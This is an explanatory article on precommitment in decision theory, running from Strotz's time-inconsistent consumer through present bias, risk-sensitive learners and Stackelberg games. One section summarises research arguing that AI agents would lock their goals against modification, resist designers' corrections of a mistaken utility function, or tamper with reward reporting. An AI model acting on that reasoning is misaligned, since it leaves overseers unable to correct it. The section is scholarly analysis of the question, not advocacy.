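# Precommitment by artificial agents: when an agent gains, by its own lights, from binding its future choices

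## What a commitment is, and when it adds nothing

Precommitment, or commitment for short, is an act by which an agent removes, penalises or fixes some of its own later choices. In the best-known example, Homer's Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In decision theory, the study of rational choice, an agent is anything that chooses based on preferences and beliefs, including people, firms and computer programs. It is not obvious why an agent would want fewer or worse options. Andreou poses a dilemma in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*. Committing to an option looks redundant if the agent prefers it anyway, and irrational if the agent does not.

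Economists took up the subject in the 1950s. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked how a consumer should act if he realizes he will later abandon the spending plan that looks best to him today. He was studying how people bind themselves against their later selves. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) dealt with binding oneself against other people, who may give way once they see that the other side cannot. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1984) used Odysseus as the model for a general study of why people restrict their own future choices.

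### Trees, plans and ways of choosing over time

A decision tree is a diagram of choices spread over time. At a decision node, the agent picks the branch. At a chance node, something outside the agent's control determines the branch, and the agent assigns a probability to each one. Every path ends in an outcome, and the agent's utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes it prefers. The expected utility of a course of action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A plan specifies what the agent will do at every decision node it might reach, including those it would reach only through bad luck.

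At his first decision node, Odysseus chooses between being tied to the mast and sailing free. If he sails free, he reaches a second node, where he chooses between staying on the island and going home while hearing the Sirens' song. Suppose that before the voyage he assigns a utility of 10 to going home untied, 7 to going home after the mild humiliation of being tied up, and 0 to staying on the island. Suppose also that he is certain the song will change what he wants.

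An agent using *myopic choice* compares only the options immediately on offer, without looking ahead. A myopic Odysseus sails free because the ropes would hurt. An agent using *naive choice* picks the plan that looks best now, and picks again at each later point, without foreseeing changes of mind. A naive Odysseus also sails free, intending to go home afterwards, but ends up on the island. An agent using *sophisticated choice* predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will in fact carry out. A sophisticated Odysseus rules out "sail free, then go home" because he would not follow it, compares 7 with 0, and asks for the ropes. An agent using *resolute choice* follows a plan because it adopted that plan, with no outside device.

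The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats the myopic and naive approaches as one. They are worth distinguishing, because a naive chooser does look ahead but mispredicts its own future choices. The same entry denies that Odysseus is a proper case for resolute choice, because the Sirens' song changes his attitudes. Defenders of resolute choice have usually had in mind agents whose attitudes stay the same but whose preferences over gambles violate one of the standard axioms.

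An agent can commit by an outside device, by changing itself, or by resolve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives an example of an outside device: a worker who keeps failing to save joins a payroll scheme that moves part of her wages into a retirement fund, charges a significant penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. She can still spend the money, but she will not want to pay the penalty. Ropes and locks remove the option altogether. Strotz allowed for both kinds of device, since his consumer could bind himself "either irrevocably or by contriving a penalty".

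Self-modification changes the agent that chooses but not its options or their payoffs. In a story by Derek Parfit, which the entry retells, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so no threat can sway him and the robber has nothing to gain by staying. A program that overwrote its own decision rule would be doing something similar.

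Resolve changes neither the options nor the chooser's tastes. It counts as a commitment only if the earlier decision fixes the later choice, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can stick to a plan it no longer prefers. Andreou points out that if rational agents can be resolute, using ropes and penalties may be a needlessly roundabout way to get what a firm decision would achieve without them.

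### A test for whether a commitment pays

An agent gains from a commitment, by its own lights, when the preferences and beliefs that it has at the time of committing favour the commitment. In numbers:

value of the commitment = expected utility of the committed plan − expected utility of the uncommitted baseline − cost of committing

The agent strictly prefers to commit only if this is above zero. At exactly zero it has no reason to bother.

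The uncommitted baseline is what the agent foresees it would do, and get, if it made no commitment. That can fall well short of the best plan it can imagine. For Odysseus the committed plan brings him home, which is worth 10, the ropes cost him 3, and his baseline is the island at 0, so the commitment is worth 7. Had he trusted himself to sail on, his baseline would have been 10 and the same ropes would have been worth −3. Nothing about the ropes differs between the two calculations, only his forecast of his own conduct. (Their discomfort must enter once only, either as a cost or as part of the outcome.)

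### Why the ideal agent has no use for ropes

An agent that maximises expected utility gains nothing from commitment if the following conditions hold. Its utilities stay fixed. It updates its beliefs by conditionalisation, the Bayesian rule on which its new probability for anything is its old probability conditional on what it has just learned. It has perfect recall, so it never forgets what it has learned or done. Its decision tree is finite. The chance of each event in its surroundings does not depend on its commitments or dispositions. It knows all of this. The proof works backwards from the ends of the tree.

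The tree represents the decision from the agent's own standpoint, with a chance node wherever the agent learns something. For any node, let W be the agent's expected utility if it picks the best option at every choice from that node on. The claim is that no plan followed from that node on has an expected utility above W.

1. At an outcome there is nothing left to choose. Every plan yields the utility of that outcome, which is W.
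2. At a chance node, a plan's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities at the nodes that may come next. If no plan beats W at any of those nodes, none beats the average of the Ws, because the weights are the same for all plans.
3. At a decision node, the agent moves to the next node with the largest W. A rival plan moves to some next node too, gets at most the W of that node, and so gets at most the largest.
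4. The tree is finite, so working back through steps 2 and 3 reaches the first node. Choosing best at each point therefore already yields the best plan.
5. A commitment that removes options leaves a smaller set of plans, all of which were available before, and one that fixes a choice removes every option but one. A penalty lowers the utility of some outcomes and raises none. In each case the committed plan is worth at most W at the first node.

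W at the first node is also the uncommitted baseline, because the agent will choose in this way. Its utilities do not change, and its later probabilities are its present ones conditional on reaching that point, so an option that is best from the later standpoint is also best from the earlier one. The value of any commitment is therefore at most zero, and it is negative if the act of committing itself lowers the agent's utility. If two options are equally good later, they are also equally good in advance, so the agent loses nothing by taking either.

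Strotz had found a special case of this. His consumer spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and gives less weight to later pleasures. If he discounts the future at a constant rate, he gives 1957 and 1958 the same relative weight in 1957 as he did in 1956, so he sticks to each plan when the time comes. Strotz called this the harmony case, and held that precommitment is never attractive to such a person. So an agent with "fixed utilities" can be impatient, as long as its ranking of the outcomes still ahead of it doesn't change.

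According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, Peter Hammond argued for a converse of the baseline result in papers of the 1970s and 1980s. He claimed that only a fully Bayesian agent can count on following whatever path looks best at the outset. Critics reject either the sophisticated choice he assumed or his idea of consistency over time. This dispute is about how far an agent can depart from the Bayesian ideal before its later choices stop matching its plans, so it doesn't affect the baseline result.

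The proof requires the agent to see the whole tree, which no real agent does for long. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) studies finite trees that a limited reasoner has to cut short. It replaces the outcome at each cut with a subjective evaluation, much as chess programs score positions they have not searched to the end. The backward argument still works on the shortened tree, but it is a weaker guide to what the agent will do once it sees further, unless the agent expects its later evaluations to agree on average with its present ones.

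### A worked case, and the value of free information

Suppose two states of the world are equally likely, and the agent will learn which one holds before it chooses. Option a yields 10 in the first state and 0 in the second. Option b yields 6 in both. The last column gives the value of each commitment before subtracting its cost.

| What the agent does now | First state | Second state | Expected utility | Value against waiting |
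|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits, then chooses | 10 | 6 | 8 | – |
| Commits to a in the first state and b in the second | 10 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Commits to b | 6 | 6 | 6 | −2 |
| Commits to a | 10 | 0 | 5 | −3 |
| Puts a penalty of 3 on choosing b | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | −1.5 |

An agent that waits will take a in the first state and b in the second. Committing to that contingent plan wouldn't change what it does, so even a tiny fee would make committing worse than waiting. The other commitments require a worse choice in at least one state. In the example, keeping the choice open is worth 2 more than the best fixed option. Strotz thought that people bind themselves less often than one might expect because uncertainty about their future tastes and opportunities makes them willing to give something up for a wider choice later.

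Those 2 units are also the value of the information. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected-utility maximiser never does worse, in expectation, by making a free observation before it decides. Schwarz gives a compact version of the proof in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. An agent that decides now must pick one option for every case, so its expected utility is the maximum of the options' averages, here the larger of 5 and 6. An agent that looks first can pick the best option for each thing it might learn, so its expected utility is the average of the maxima, here half of 10 plus half of 6. The maximum of the averages never exceeds the average of the maxima, and the two are equal only if one option is best whatever the agent learns.

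Committing now to a single option means deciding without the evidence, so Good's theorem already covers that kind of commitment. The argument from the ends of the tree applies the same comparison at every decision node. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the point back before Good, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

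Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the proof's assumptions, and its examples of how they can fail help show when commitments become useful. One example is a compulsive loser, who learns correctly from the evidence and then picks the worst option. In the example above, he would take b in the first state and a in the second, for an expected utility of 3. Another is a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a worm into his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes. He would make the same choices. Either of them, foreseeing this, should be glad to give up any amount of utility below 3 to commit to b now.

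The theorem holds under a weaker condition than conditionalisation. Skyrms shows that it is enough for the agent to trust its coming change of belief, which the prisoner with the worm does not. Trust here means that the agent's present probability for a claim, on the supposition that it will later give the claim probability p, is also p.

The free observation must also leave everything else as it was. In one of Schwarz's counterexamples, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes according to whether she expected the agent to look out of the window before choosing one. If she expected it to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white box. If not, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black box. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, it takes the white box, with an expected payoff of $1. If it looks, it becomes confident that she foresaw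 this and takes the black box, whose expected payoff, judged before looking, is 50 cents. These calculations assume causal decision theory, which judges an act by its expected effects. Looking is bad for the agent, even though the view is irrelevant to the boxes, because the predictor responded to the agent's disposition to look.

In a second counterexample to Good's conclusion, a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography would rather not see a plot summary first, because knowing the villain would spoil the novel. She can leave the summary unread, which is an ordinary choice at the first node. An agent can therefore have good reason to refuse information and still gain nothing from binding itself.

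### Preferences with gaps

An expected-utility maximiser has complete preferences, meaning that given any two options, it prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice describes Kay, who is choosing between a six-day beach holiday with her children and a two-month course in oil painting. She prefers neither. If she were indifferent, a small improvement to either option should make her prefer it. But she likes a seven-day holiday better than the six-day one and still does not prefer it to the course.

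Kay has no preference between the holiday and the course, and would still have none if one of them were made slightly better or worse. This is called a preferential gap, and preferences with at least one such gap are incomplete.

Theorists often represent an agent like Kay by several utility functions, each of which ranks all the options completely. These functions are called subagents, but they are only used to build or describe the agent. For example, one of Kay's subagents might track time with her children, assigning 6 to the short holiday, 7 to the long one and 2 to the course. Another might track her painting, assigning 1 to either holiday and 8 to the course. Kay's preferences then follow from the unanimity rule, which says that an agent prefers one option to another when no subagent ranks the first lower and at least one ranks it higher. Kay prefers seven days at the beach to six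 because the first subagent ranks the longer holiday higher and the second ranks the two equally. The subagents disagree about whether either holiday is better than the course, and that disagreement is the gap in her preferences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory gives nearly the same rule, which many theorists endorse as a limit on choice. An agent may not choose an option if some available alternative has at least as high an expected utility on every function and a higher one on at least one. The rule excludes the six-day holiday whenever the seven-day holiday is available. It does not settle the choice between the seven-day holiday and the course, and theorists who accept it still disagree about how an agent should choose among the options that remain.

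Gaps can break step 3 of the baseline proof, where the agent moves to the next node with the largest W, because there may be no largest W when two utility functions disagree. Unlike ties, gaps can also harm the agent. Kay could swap the seven-day holiday for the course, and later swap the course for the six-day holiday, without ever choosing against a preference, and end up with something she likes less than what she started with.

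An agent that picks the best available option at every point can therefore gain from a commitment only where at least one of these conditions fails:

- Its utilities stay fixed and it updates by conditionalisation, so that its later choices carry out the plan that looks best now.
- Other agents do not change what they do in response to its commitments.
- Nothing in its surroundings predicts its choices or responds to the kind of chooser it is.
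- It remembers what it has learned and done.
- The tree is finite, so there is a last choice from which to reason back.
- Its preferences are complete.

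## An agent whose later choices will depart from its plan

It took the Sirens' song to change what Odysseus wanted. Some agents drop a plan merely because time has passed. Economists often model them with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which everything that is not immediate loses part of its value:

value at time t = u(t) + β × [δ × u(t+1) + δ² × u(t+2) + …]

Here u(t) is the utility that arrives at time t. The discount factor δ multiplies that utility once for each period of delay, while the present-bias factor β multiplies all future utility just once, however long the delay. If β is 1, the agent discounts at a constant rate, and Strotz showed that such an agent has no use for precommitment.

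Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1, so there is no other discounting. At time 1, the agent will choose between 10 immediately and 15 at time 2. At time 0, both rewards are in the future, so the agent values them at 5 and 7.5 and wants to wait for the 15. At time 1, it values the 10 in full and the 15 still at 7.5, so it takes the 10. If it foresees this at time 0, its uncommitted baseline is 5, and a commitment to wait is worth 2.5 to it before subtracting anything it gives up to commit.

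A penalty would work as well as a lock. At time 1, taking the 10 is worth 2.5 more to the agent than waiting, so an immediate fine of 3 for taking it is enough to make the agent wait, and the agent never pays the fine. A fine of 2 is worse than no fine, because the agent still takes the 10 and has 8 left after paying, which is worth only 4 from the standpoint of time 0.

Strotz said he used a device of this kind himself, having his university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although this lost him interest he could have used. For people who cannot bind themselves, he described a second strategy, consistent planning, also called sophisticated choice. Consistent planning gains the agent nothing in the example above, because the agent has nothing to decide at time 0. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which it recovers most of the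 loss. At the first step, the agent weights the rewards of the first three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At the second step, it will weight the second and third rewards by 3 and 1.

| Course of action | Rewards | Value at the first step | Value at the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe reward now | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Go on, then take the early reward | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Go on, then hold out for the late reward | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

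A naive agent continues, expecting 9, but gets 5. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would not stick to its plan, so it takes 8. An agent that can bind itself gets 9, so commitment is worth 1 to the sophisticated agent. The naive agent would benefit most from being bound, but it would not give up any payoff to be bound, because it expects to get 9 either way.

### Which discount functions keep an agent to its plan

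Lattimore and Hutter work with general reinforcement learners, agents that act step by step and receive a reward and an observation after each action, in an environment that may respond to everything that has happened so far. They let the agent's discounting depend on its age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that the agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. They prove that the agent will keep to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

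d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

If an agent multiplies all its remaining weights by the same number as it ages, every plan's value changes in proportion and the best plan stays the best. If the ratio between the weights of two future dates changes, however, a reward at each date can be sized so that the agent prefers one before the change and the other after it. The present-biased agent can reverse its preference in this way because at time 0 it weights times 1 and 2 equally, but at time 1 it gives time 1 twice the weight of time 2.

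Strotz's result follows as a special case of the theorem. He assumed that the weight of a reward depends only on how far off it is, so moving forward one step shifts all the weights by one place. The theorem requires this shift to multiply every weight by the same number. Each weight must then be a fixed fraction of the one before, which is geometric discounting.

An agent is time-consistent if the weight it gives a reward depends only on the calendar date when the reward arrives, whatever curve those weights follow. For example, it could care equally about every step up to a fixed date and not at all about later ones. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), which applies the theory to a working agent, favours a time-consistent function under which the agent looks further ahead as it ages.

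A hyperbolic curve can also be harmless. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) points out that a discount function can represent the probability that the process has not yet ended. If the agent is still running at time k, it divides all later survival probabilities by the probability of surviving to k. The theorem allows this rescaling, so the agent keeps to its plan. Its later choices can depart from the plan only if it restarts the same curve at every moment.

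An agent that keeps departing from its plan can end up with nothing, as an example from Lattimore and Hutter shows. Their agent cares only about the current step and the next one. It can collect a single reward at any time, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At every step it prefers to wait one more, so it never collects the reward. Programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead in a game discount the future in the same way, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble because few games reward endless delay.

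Foresight helps this agent but doesn't determine what it will do. Lattimore and Hutter treat the chooser at each step as a separate player and look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of choices that no single player would gain by departing from at any point. There are two such equilibria here. In one, the players at even steps would collect, so the first player waits and the reward is 2/3, the most any commitment could bring. In the other, the players at odd steps would collect, so the first player takes 1/2 at once, because waiting would push the reward beyond its horizon. A commitment to collect at the second step would then bring it 1/6 more.

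Judged from the first step, an agent that keeps re-planning loses at most the sum of the differences between the discount weights it uses at successive steps, plus the difference between its first and last sets of weights, over the period that matters to its total. An agent that foresaw the re-planning at the first step would gain the amount of that loss by binding itself. An agent whose discounting departs from the geometric form only through rounding errors should therefore gain almost nothing from a commitment.

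### A learner that guards against its worst outcomes

An agent's attitude to risk can also lead it to change its plan. Designers of software for finance or robotics may care more about bad outcomes than about the average, and a common measure for this is conditional value at risk (CVaR). A plan's CVaR at level α is the average of its worst outcomes that together have probability α. At level one half, it is the average of the worse half.

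Suppose the agent receives 10 if a fair coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the agent chooses between a sure 1 and a gamble with an even chance of 4 or 0.

| Plan for tails | CVaR before the toss | CVaR after tails | Expected reward before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Take the sure 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |

Suppose an agent scores each option by the average of the worse half of its possible outcomes. If a fair coin lands tails, the agent will choose between a sure 1 and a gamble with equal chances of 4 and 0. Before the toss, the worse half of the outcomes is everything that can happen after tails, so the agent scores a plan to gamble at 2 and a plan to take the sure 1 at 1. After tails, it applies the same rule to the outcomes that remain. The worse half of the gamble is now the 0, so the agent takes the sure 1. Before the toss, the agent foresees this choice, so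 its score without a commitment is 1. Committing to gamble would raise that score to 2, a gain of 1.

That is a gain of one point of CVaR, the criterion the agent uses instead of expected utility. An agent that maximised expected reward would gamble both before and after the toss, so it would gain nothing from the commitment. The CVaR agent differs because what it prefers after tails depends on what heads would have brought. If heads gave 0 instead of 10, both plans would score 0 before the toss. If heads gave 1,000, the scores in the table would not change, since the agent ignores the better half of outcomes.

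In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to do well on a measure of risk, the precommitted policy is the one that maximises the criterion as judged at the start. To carry it out, the learner has to remember what it was aiming for. A standard identity shows how:

CVaR at level α = the largest value, over all targets b, of b − (expected shortfall below b) / α

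In the example, a target of 4 works. Before the toss, the gamble has an expected shortfall of 1 and scores 4 − 2 = 2, while the sure 1 has an expected shortfall of 1.5 and scores 4 − 3 = 1. If the learner keeps the target of 4 after tails, it gambles, because the gamble's expected shortfall is 2 and the sure 1 falls short by 3. With the target fixed, the learner is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is minus the shortfall, so it needs no commitment device beyond keeping that target. If rewards arrive at several points, it must also keep track of what it has earned so far.

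The other approach gives up the original criterion. A nested risk measure scores the last stage first, given what has happened by then, and uses that score as the outcome of the stage before. After tails, nested CVaR gives the gamble a score of 0 and the sure 1 a score of 1. Before the toss, it gives the plan to gamble and the plan to take the sure 1 those same scores. The agent therefore plans to take the sure 1 and does so, which means it gains nothing from commitment. But nested CVaR grows more cautious as stages are added. If ten fair coin tosses in a row decide the outcome, the score at level one half depends only on the worst of 1,024 possible sequences.

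*Beyond CVaR* (2025) distinguishes dynamic consistency, a property of a system of preferences, from time-consistency, a property of a policy judged by those preferences. Dynamically consistent preferences guarantee a time-consistent policy only if the best policy is unique, because an agent might otherwise switch between equally good plans. The paper uses static spectral risk measures, which blend CVaR at several levels and score the total as judged at the outset.

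*Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) shows that if no other policy uniformly beats a given policy, a nested risk measure can be constructed under which that policy is time-consistent. So a policy's time consistency under some risk measure is a poor reason to adopt either the policy or the measure, and a designer still has to decide which risks matter.

Risk-averse agents can also differ in which risk they avoid. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) distinguishes the risk of a low total reward from the risk of a low reward at any one stage. The per-stage measure in effect treats the reward as a draw from a random step, with later steps less likely to be drawn. An agent that is certain to get 10 and 0 on alternate steps faces no risk in its total, but the zeros count as bad outcomes on the per-stage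 measure. Two risk-averse learners that use different measures may therefore disagree about whether a given commitment is worth making.

### An agent that expects its goals to change

An agent may depart from its plan because of present bias or risk aversion, which are part of how it judges its options, or because someone rewrites its goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. An agent judges every possible future by its current utility function. A later version with a different function will pursue different outcomes, which will usually be worse by the current function, so the agent expects to do better if it prevents the change. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, gives the example of a chess robot that resists having checkers added to its goals,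 because it would then play less chess.

Under the test for commitment, suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if its goals stay the same and 2 if they are altered, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that they will be altered. Its baseline is 8.4, so a lock on its goals is worth up to 1.6. If the change would only improve its chess and not alter what it wants, the agent would expect a utility above 10 from the change, and the lock would do harm.

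The argument allows exceptions. The same page describes a very poor system that accepts payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that agrees to keep only some of its goals because the alternative is destruction. Both systems still judge the change by their present goals, and refusing it would leave them even worse off by those goals.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument as theorems in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action affects the world and also selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. How the agent uses this power depends on how it values the future.

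- A hedonistic agent scores future events by the utility function it will have then. Its best move is to install a function that gives the maximum of 1 to everything. In their example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it do this, and no longer has any reason to win.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function but assumes that its present policy will go on choosing. It is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident.
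- A realistic agent scores the future by its present function and recognises that the modified agent will do the choosing.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every action the realistic agent goes on to take is as good, by its original utility function, as the one its original policy would have chosen. This holds because a successor that would act worse after some possible observation has a lower expected value now, so the agent doesn't select it. The theorem covers only situations the agent reaches, and it assumes that the environment does not react to changes inside the agent. It also concerns only the utility function, so a realistic chess program might still tamper with the board program that reports its wins.

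This agrees with the baseline result, since a realistic agent with fixed utilities gains nothing by rewriting itself. It does gain if its design would otherwise make it depart from its present goals. Everitt and colleagues give two examples. If designers build an agent whose utility function changes as it learns about human values, the agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. If they make it explore by trying random actions, it may remove that feature. An agent with a fixed utility function that treated the right values as an unknown fact would have no motive to stop learning, because learning about values would be free information for it.

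The same reasoning applies to present bias. If the time-0 agent with β = 0.5 could freely rewrite itself, it would remove the bias from time 1 onwards in a single rewrite. It would install a successor that keeps today's weights but ties them to dates: 1 for time 0 and 0.5 for every later time. The successor weights times 1 and 2 equally, so it waits for the 15. It would be just as patient in every later choice, and by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem it would never want to revise a plan.

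### When temptation itself is costly

In all these cases, commitment pays because the agent would otherwise do the wrong thing later. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) describes a person who gains from commitment even if she would have done the right thing anyway. In the morning she prefers a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger, but she knows she will crave the hamburger by lunchtime. She may choose a vegetarian restaurant to avoid the effort of resisting the craving, even if she is sure she would resist it.

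They start from preferences over menus, the sets of options that she may face later. She has a preference for commitment if she strictly prefers a smaller menu to a larger one that contains it. Their formula for the value of a menu A uses two functions, u for how she ranks options when there is no temptation and v for how tempting each option is:

U(A) = largest value of [u(x) + v(x)] in A − largest value of v(y) in A

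She picks the option with the highest sum of u and v. Self-control reduces the menu's value to her by the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one she picks. Suppose the vegetarian meal has u = 5 and v = 0, and the hamburger has u = 2 and v = 2. The vegetarian menu is worth 5 and the hamburger menu is worth 2. On the menu with both, she picks the vegetarian meal because it has the higher sum, 5 against 4. That menu is worth 5 − 2 = 3, so removing the hamburger is worth 2 to her even though she eats the same lunch. If v for the hamburger rises to 4, she picks the hamburger, so the menu with both is worth 2 and committing to the vegetarian menu is worth 3.

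Whether this is an exception to the baseline result depends on what counts as an outcome. The proof assumed that removing an option does not change the value of the others. If a vegetarian lunch after a struggle is a different outcome from the same lunch without one, then picking the restaurant is an ordinary choice between outcomes, which an expected-utility maximiser could make.

Gul and Pesendorfer derive their formula from the usual axioms of expected utility, applied to menus, and one new axiom, Set Betweenness. Under this axiom, if an agent likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she ranks the two combined no higher than A and no lower than B. This implies that only the most tempting option on a menu makes her worse off. Gul and Pesendorfer accept that some imaginable temptations break the rule. A dieter might resist crisps alone or ice cream alone but find the two together worse than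 either. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, argue that Set Betweenness excludes plausible forms of temptation that may matter in applications, and propose replacing it with two other axioms, one of which they call desire for commitment.

### Whose preferences count when the two selves disagree

If temptation is so strong that the person always gives in, Gul and Pesendorfer's model predicts the same behaviour as Strotz's, but the two differ over who benefits from commitment. In Strotz's model, the person's preferences change over time, so removing an option helps the earlier self and may hurt the later one. Gul and Pesendorfer assume that her preferences stay the same, so she is simply better off without the temptation. Their later paper, *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), draws the same contrast with the quasi-hyperbolic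 model. An observer who sees someone pay for a smaller menu may therefore be unable to tell whether the commitment hurts a later self.

In the example of the 10 and the 15, commitment leaves the time-0 agent 2.5 better off and the time-1 agent 2.5 worse off, each by its own reckoning. The test for commitment counts only the time-0 agent's gain because it is used to determine whether the agent will want to commit. It doesn't show that the earlier self's preferences should prevail. The two selves may disagree as subagents do, but the earlier one moves first, and the later one can't bind it in return.

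Strotz compared a consumer whose preferences change over time to a family of brothers who live off an estate. Each year the eldest divides the income, then dies, and the next eldest takes over. Each head of the family might set up an irrevocable trust, or favour the brothers he likes best while he can. Strotz saw no neutral way to decide whose wishes should prevail, and concluded that the idea of respecting such a consumer's own choices has no meaning.

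The earlier self has a better case for binding the later one in a CVaR learner than in an agent whose goals have been altered. The CVaR learner's two selves use the same rule, and the later one departs from the plan only because it applies the rule to a smaller part of the tree. When the goals are altered, the two selves may have nothing in common, and outsiders may side with the later one. For example, if the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, they want the corrected agent, but Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist the correction.

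Strotz offered a practical rule. He would trust a person to divide resources between two future dates as long as neither is close, because the person then has no special stake in either. The time-0 agent that wants to wait for the 15 meets a version of this standard, since it weights times 1 and 2 equally. But suppose the same agent can take a loan that gives it 6 now and costs it 10 at time 1, with no possibility of default. By its own lights the loan is worth 6 − 5 = 1, so it accepts, and the time-1 agent has to pay 10 for something it never enjoyed. Strotz thought the commitments to worry about were those that, like this loan, bring immediate pleasure but leave a later self worse off.

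## An agent that commits first while others respond

An agent whose preferences never change can still gain from a commitment if another agent sees it and responds. Game theorists call the first agent the leader and the second the follower. These games are called Stackelberg games, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a firm that sets its output before its rival does.

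### One game worked in full

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) uses a small game from Letchford and Conitzer. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Suppose both players choose at the same time and neither can commit. Top gives the row player 1 more than bottom, whatever the column player does. The column player can work this out, so it picks left and gets 1 instead of 0. The row player's baseline without commitment is therefore 2.

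Now suppose the row player can commit before the column player chooses, and the column player sees the commitment. The row player may commit to a mixed strategy, which is a lottery over its actions. If it commits to playing top with probability p, the column player expects a payoff of p from left and 2(1 − p) from right, and so picks right whenever p is below two thirds.

| Row player commits to | Left would pay the column player | Right would pay the column player | Column player picks | Row player gets | Value of the commitment before its cost |
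|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 2 | Right | 3 | 1 |
| An even mixture | 1/2 | 1 | Right | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Top with probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Right, if it breaks the tie in the row player's favour | 11/3 | 5/3 |

In the last row the column player is indifferent between the columns. The usual solution concept, strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, as *Pure or Unstable* (2026) sets out. If the column player picked left instead, the row player would get only 5/3, less than its baseline. The row player can avoid this risk with little loss of payoff by committing to top with probability 0.66. The column player then strictly prefers right, and the row player gets 3.66.

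The column player must see the lottery but not its result. If the row player tossed a coin and then announced a commitment to whichever row came up, it would get 2 half the time and 3 half the time, an average of 2.5. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) points out that randomising over which action to commit to can never beat committing to the best single action. Committing to the lottery itself can do better than the best single action, here by up to two thirds of a point.

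### Why the commitment pays, and why the leader would like to break it

If p is the probability that the row player picks top and q is the probability that the column player picks left, the row player's expected payoff is p − 2q + 3. Committing to bottom lowers p from 1 to 0, which reduces the payoff by 1, but it also lowers q from 1 to 0, which raises the payoff by 2. The row player gains only because the column player's choice changes; if that choice were fixed, playing bottom would reduce the payoff by 1.

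The baseline proof does not apply here, because removing top makes the column player stop picking left, which raises the value of bottom from 1 to 3.

The same formula shows why the row player is tempted to back out. Once the column player has picked right, q is fixed at 0, but raising p can still add up to 1 to the row player's utility. The row player would now rather play top for 4 than bottom for 3. If it had committed to the best mixture, it would also now rather play top for certain. The commitment must therefore keep binding after it has influenced the column player, even though the row player's utilities have not changed.

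The follower may gain or lose from the leader's commitment. The column player gets 1 without commitment and 2 if the row player commits to bottom, which also leaves the row player better off. But if the row player commits to its best mixture, the column player gets only 2/3.

### How general the advantage is

Any finite game can be turned into one with leaders and followers. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (2019) credits the version in which the leader commits to a mixed strategy to Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, and to Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that in a two-player game such a leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own.

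The main idea of the proof is that the leader can always commit to the strategy it would have played in the equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to that strategy, so if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff. The leader may do better still by committing to a different strategy, as the row player does above.

The result requires the leader to be able to commit to a lottery. Suppose two players each show a coin, and the leader wins 1 if the faces match and loses 1 if they differ. A leader that commits to heads always loses, because the follower shows tails. A leader that commits to showing each face with equal probability gets 0 on average, the same as it would get without committing. Conitzer notes that in every two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the best mixed commitments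 are exactly the equilibrium strategies, so the leader gains nothing by committing.

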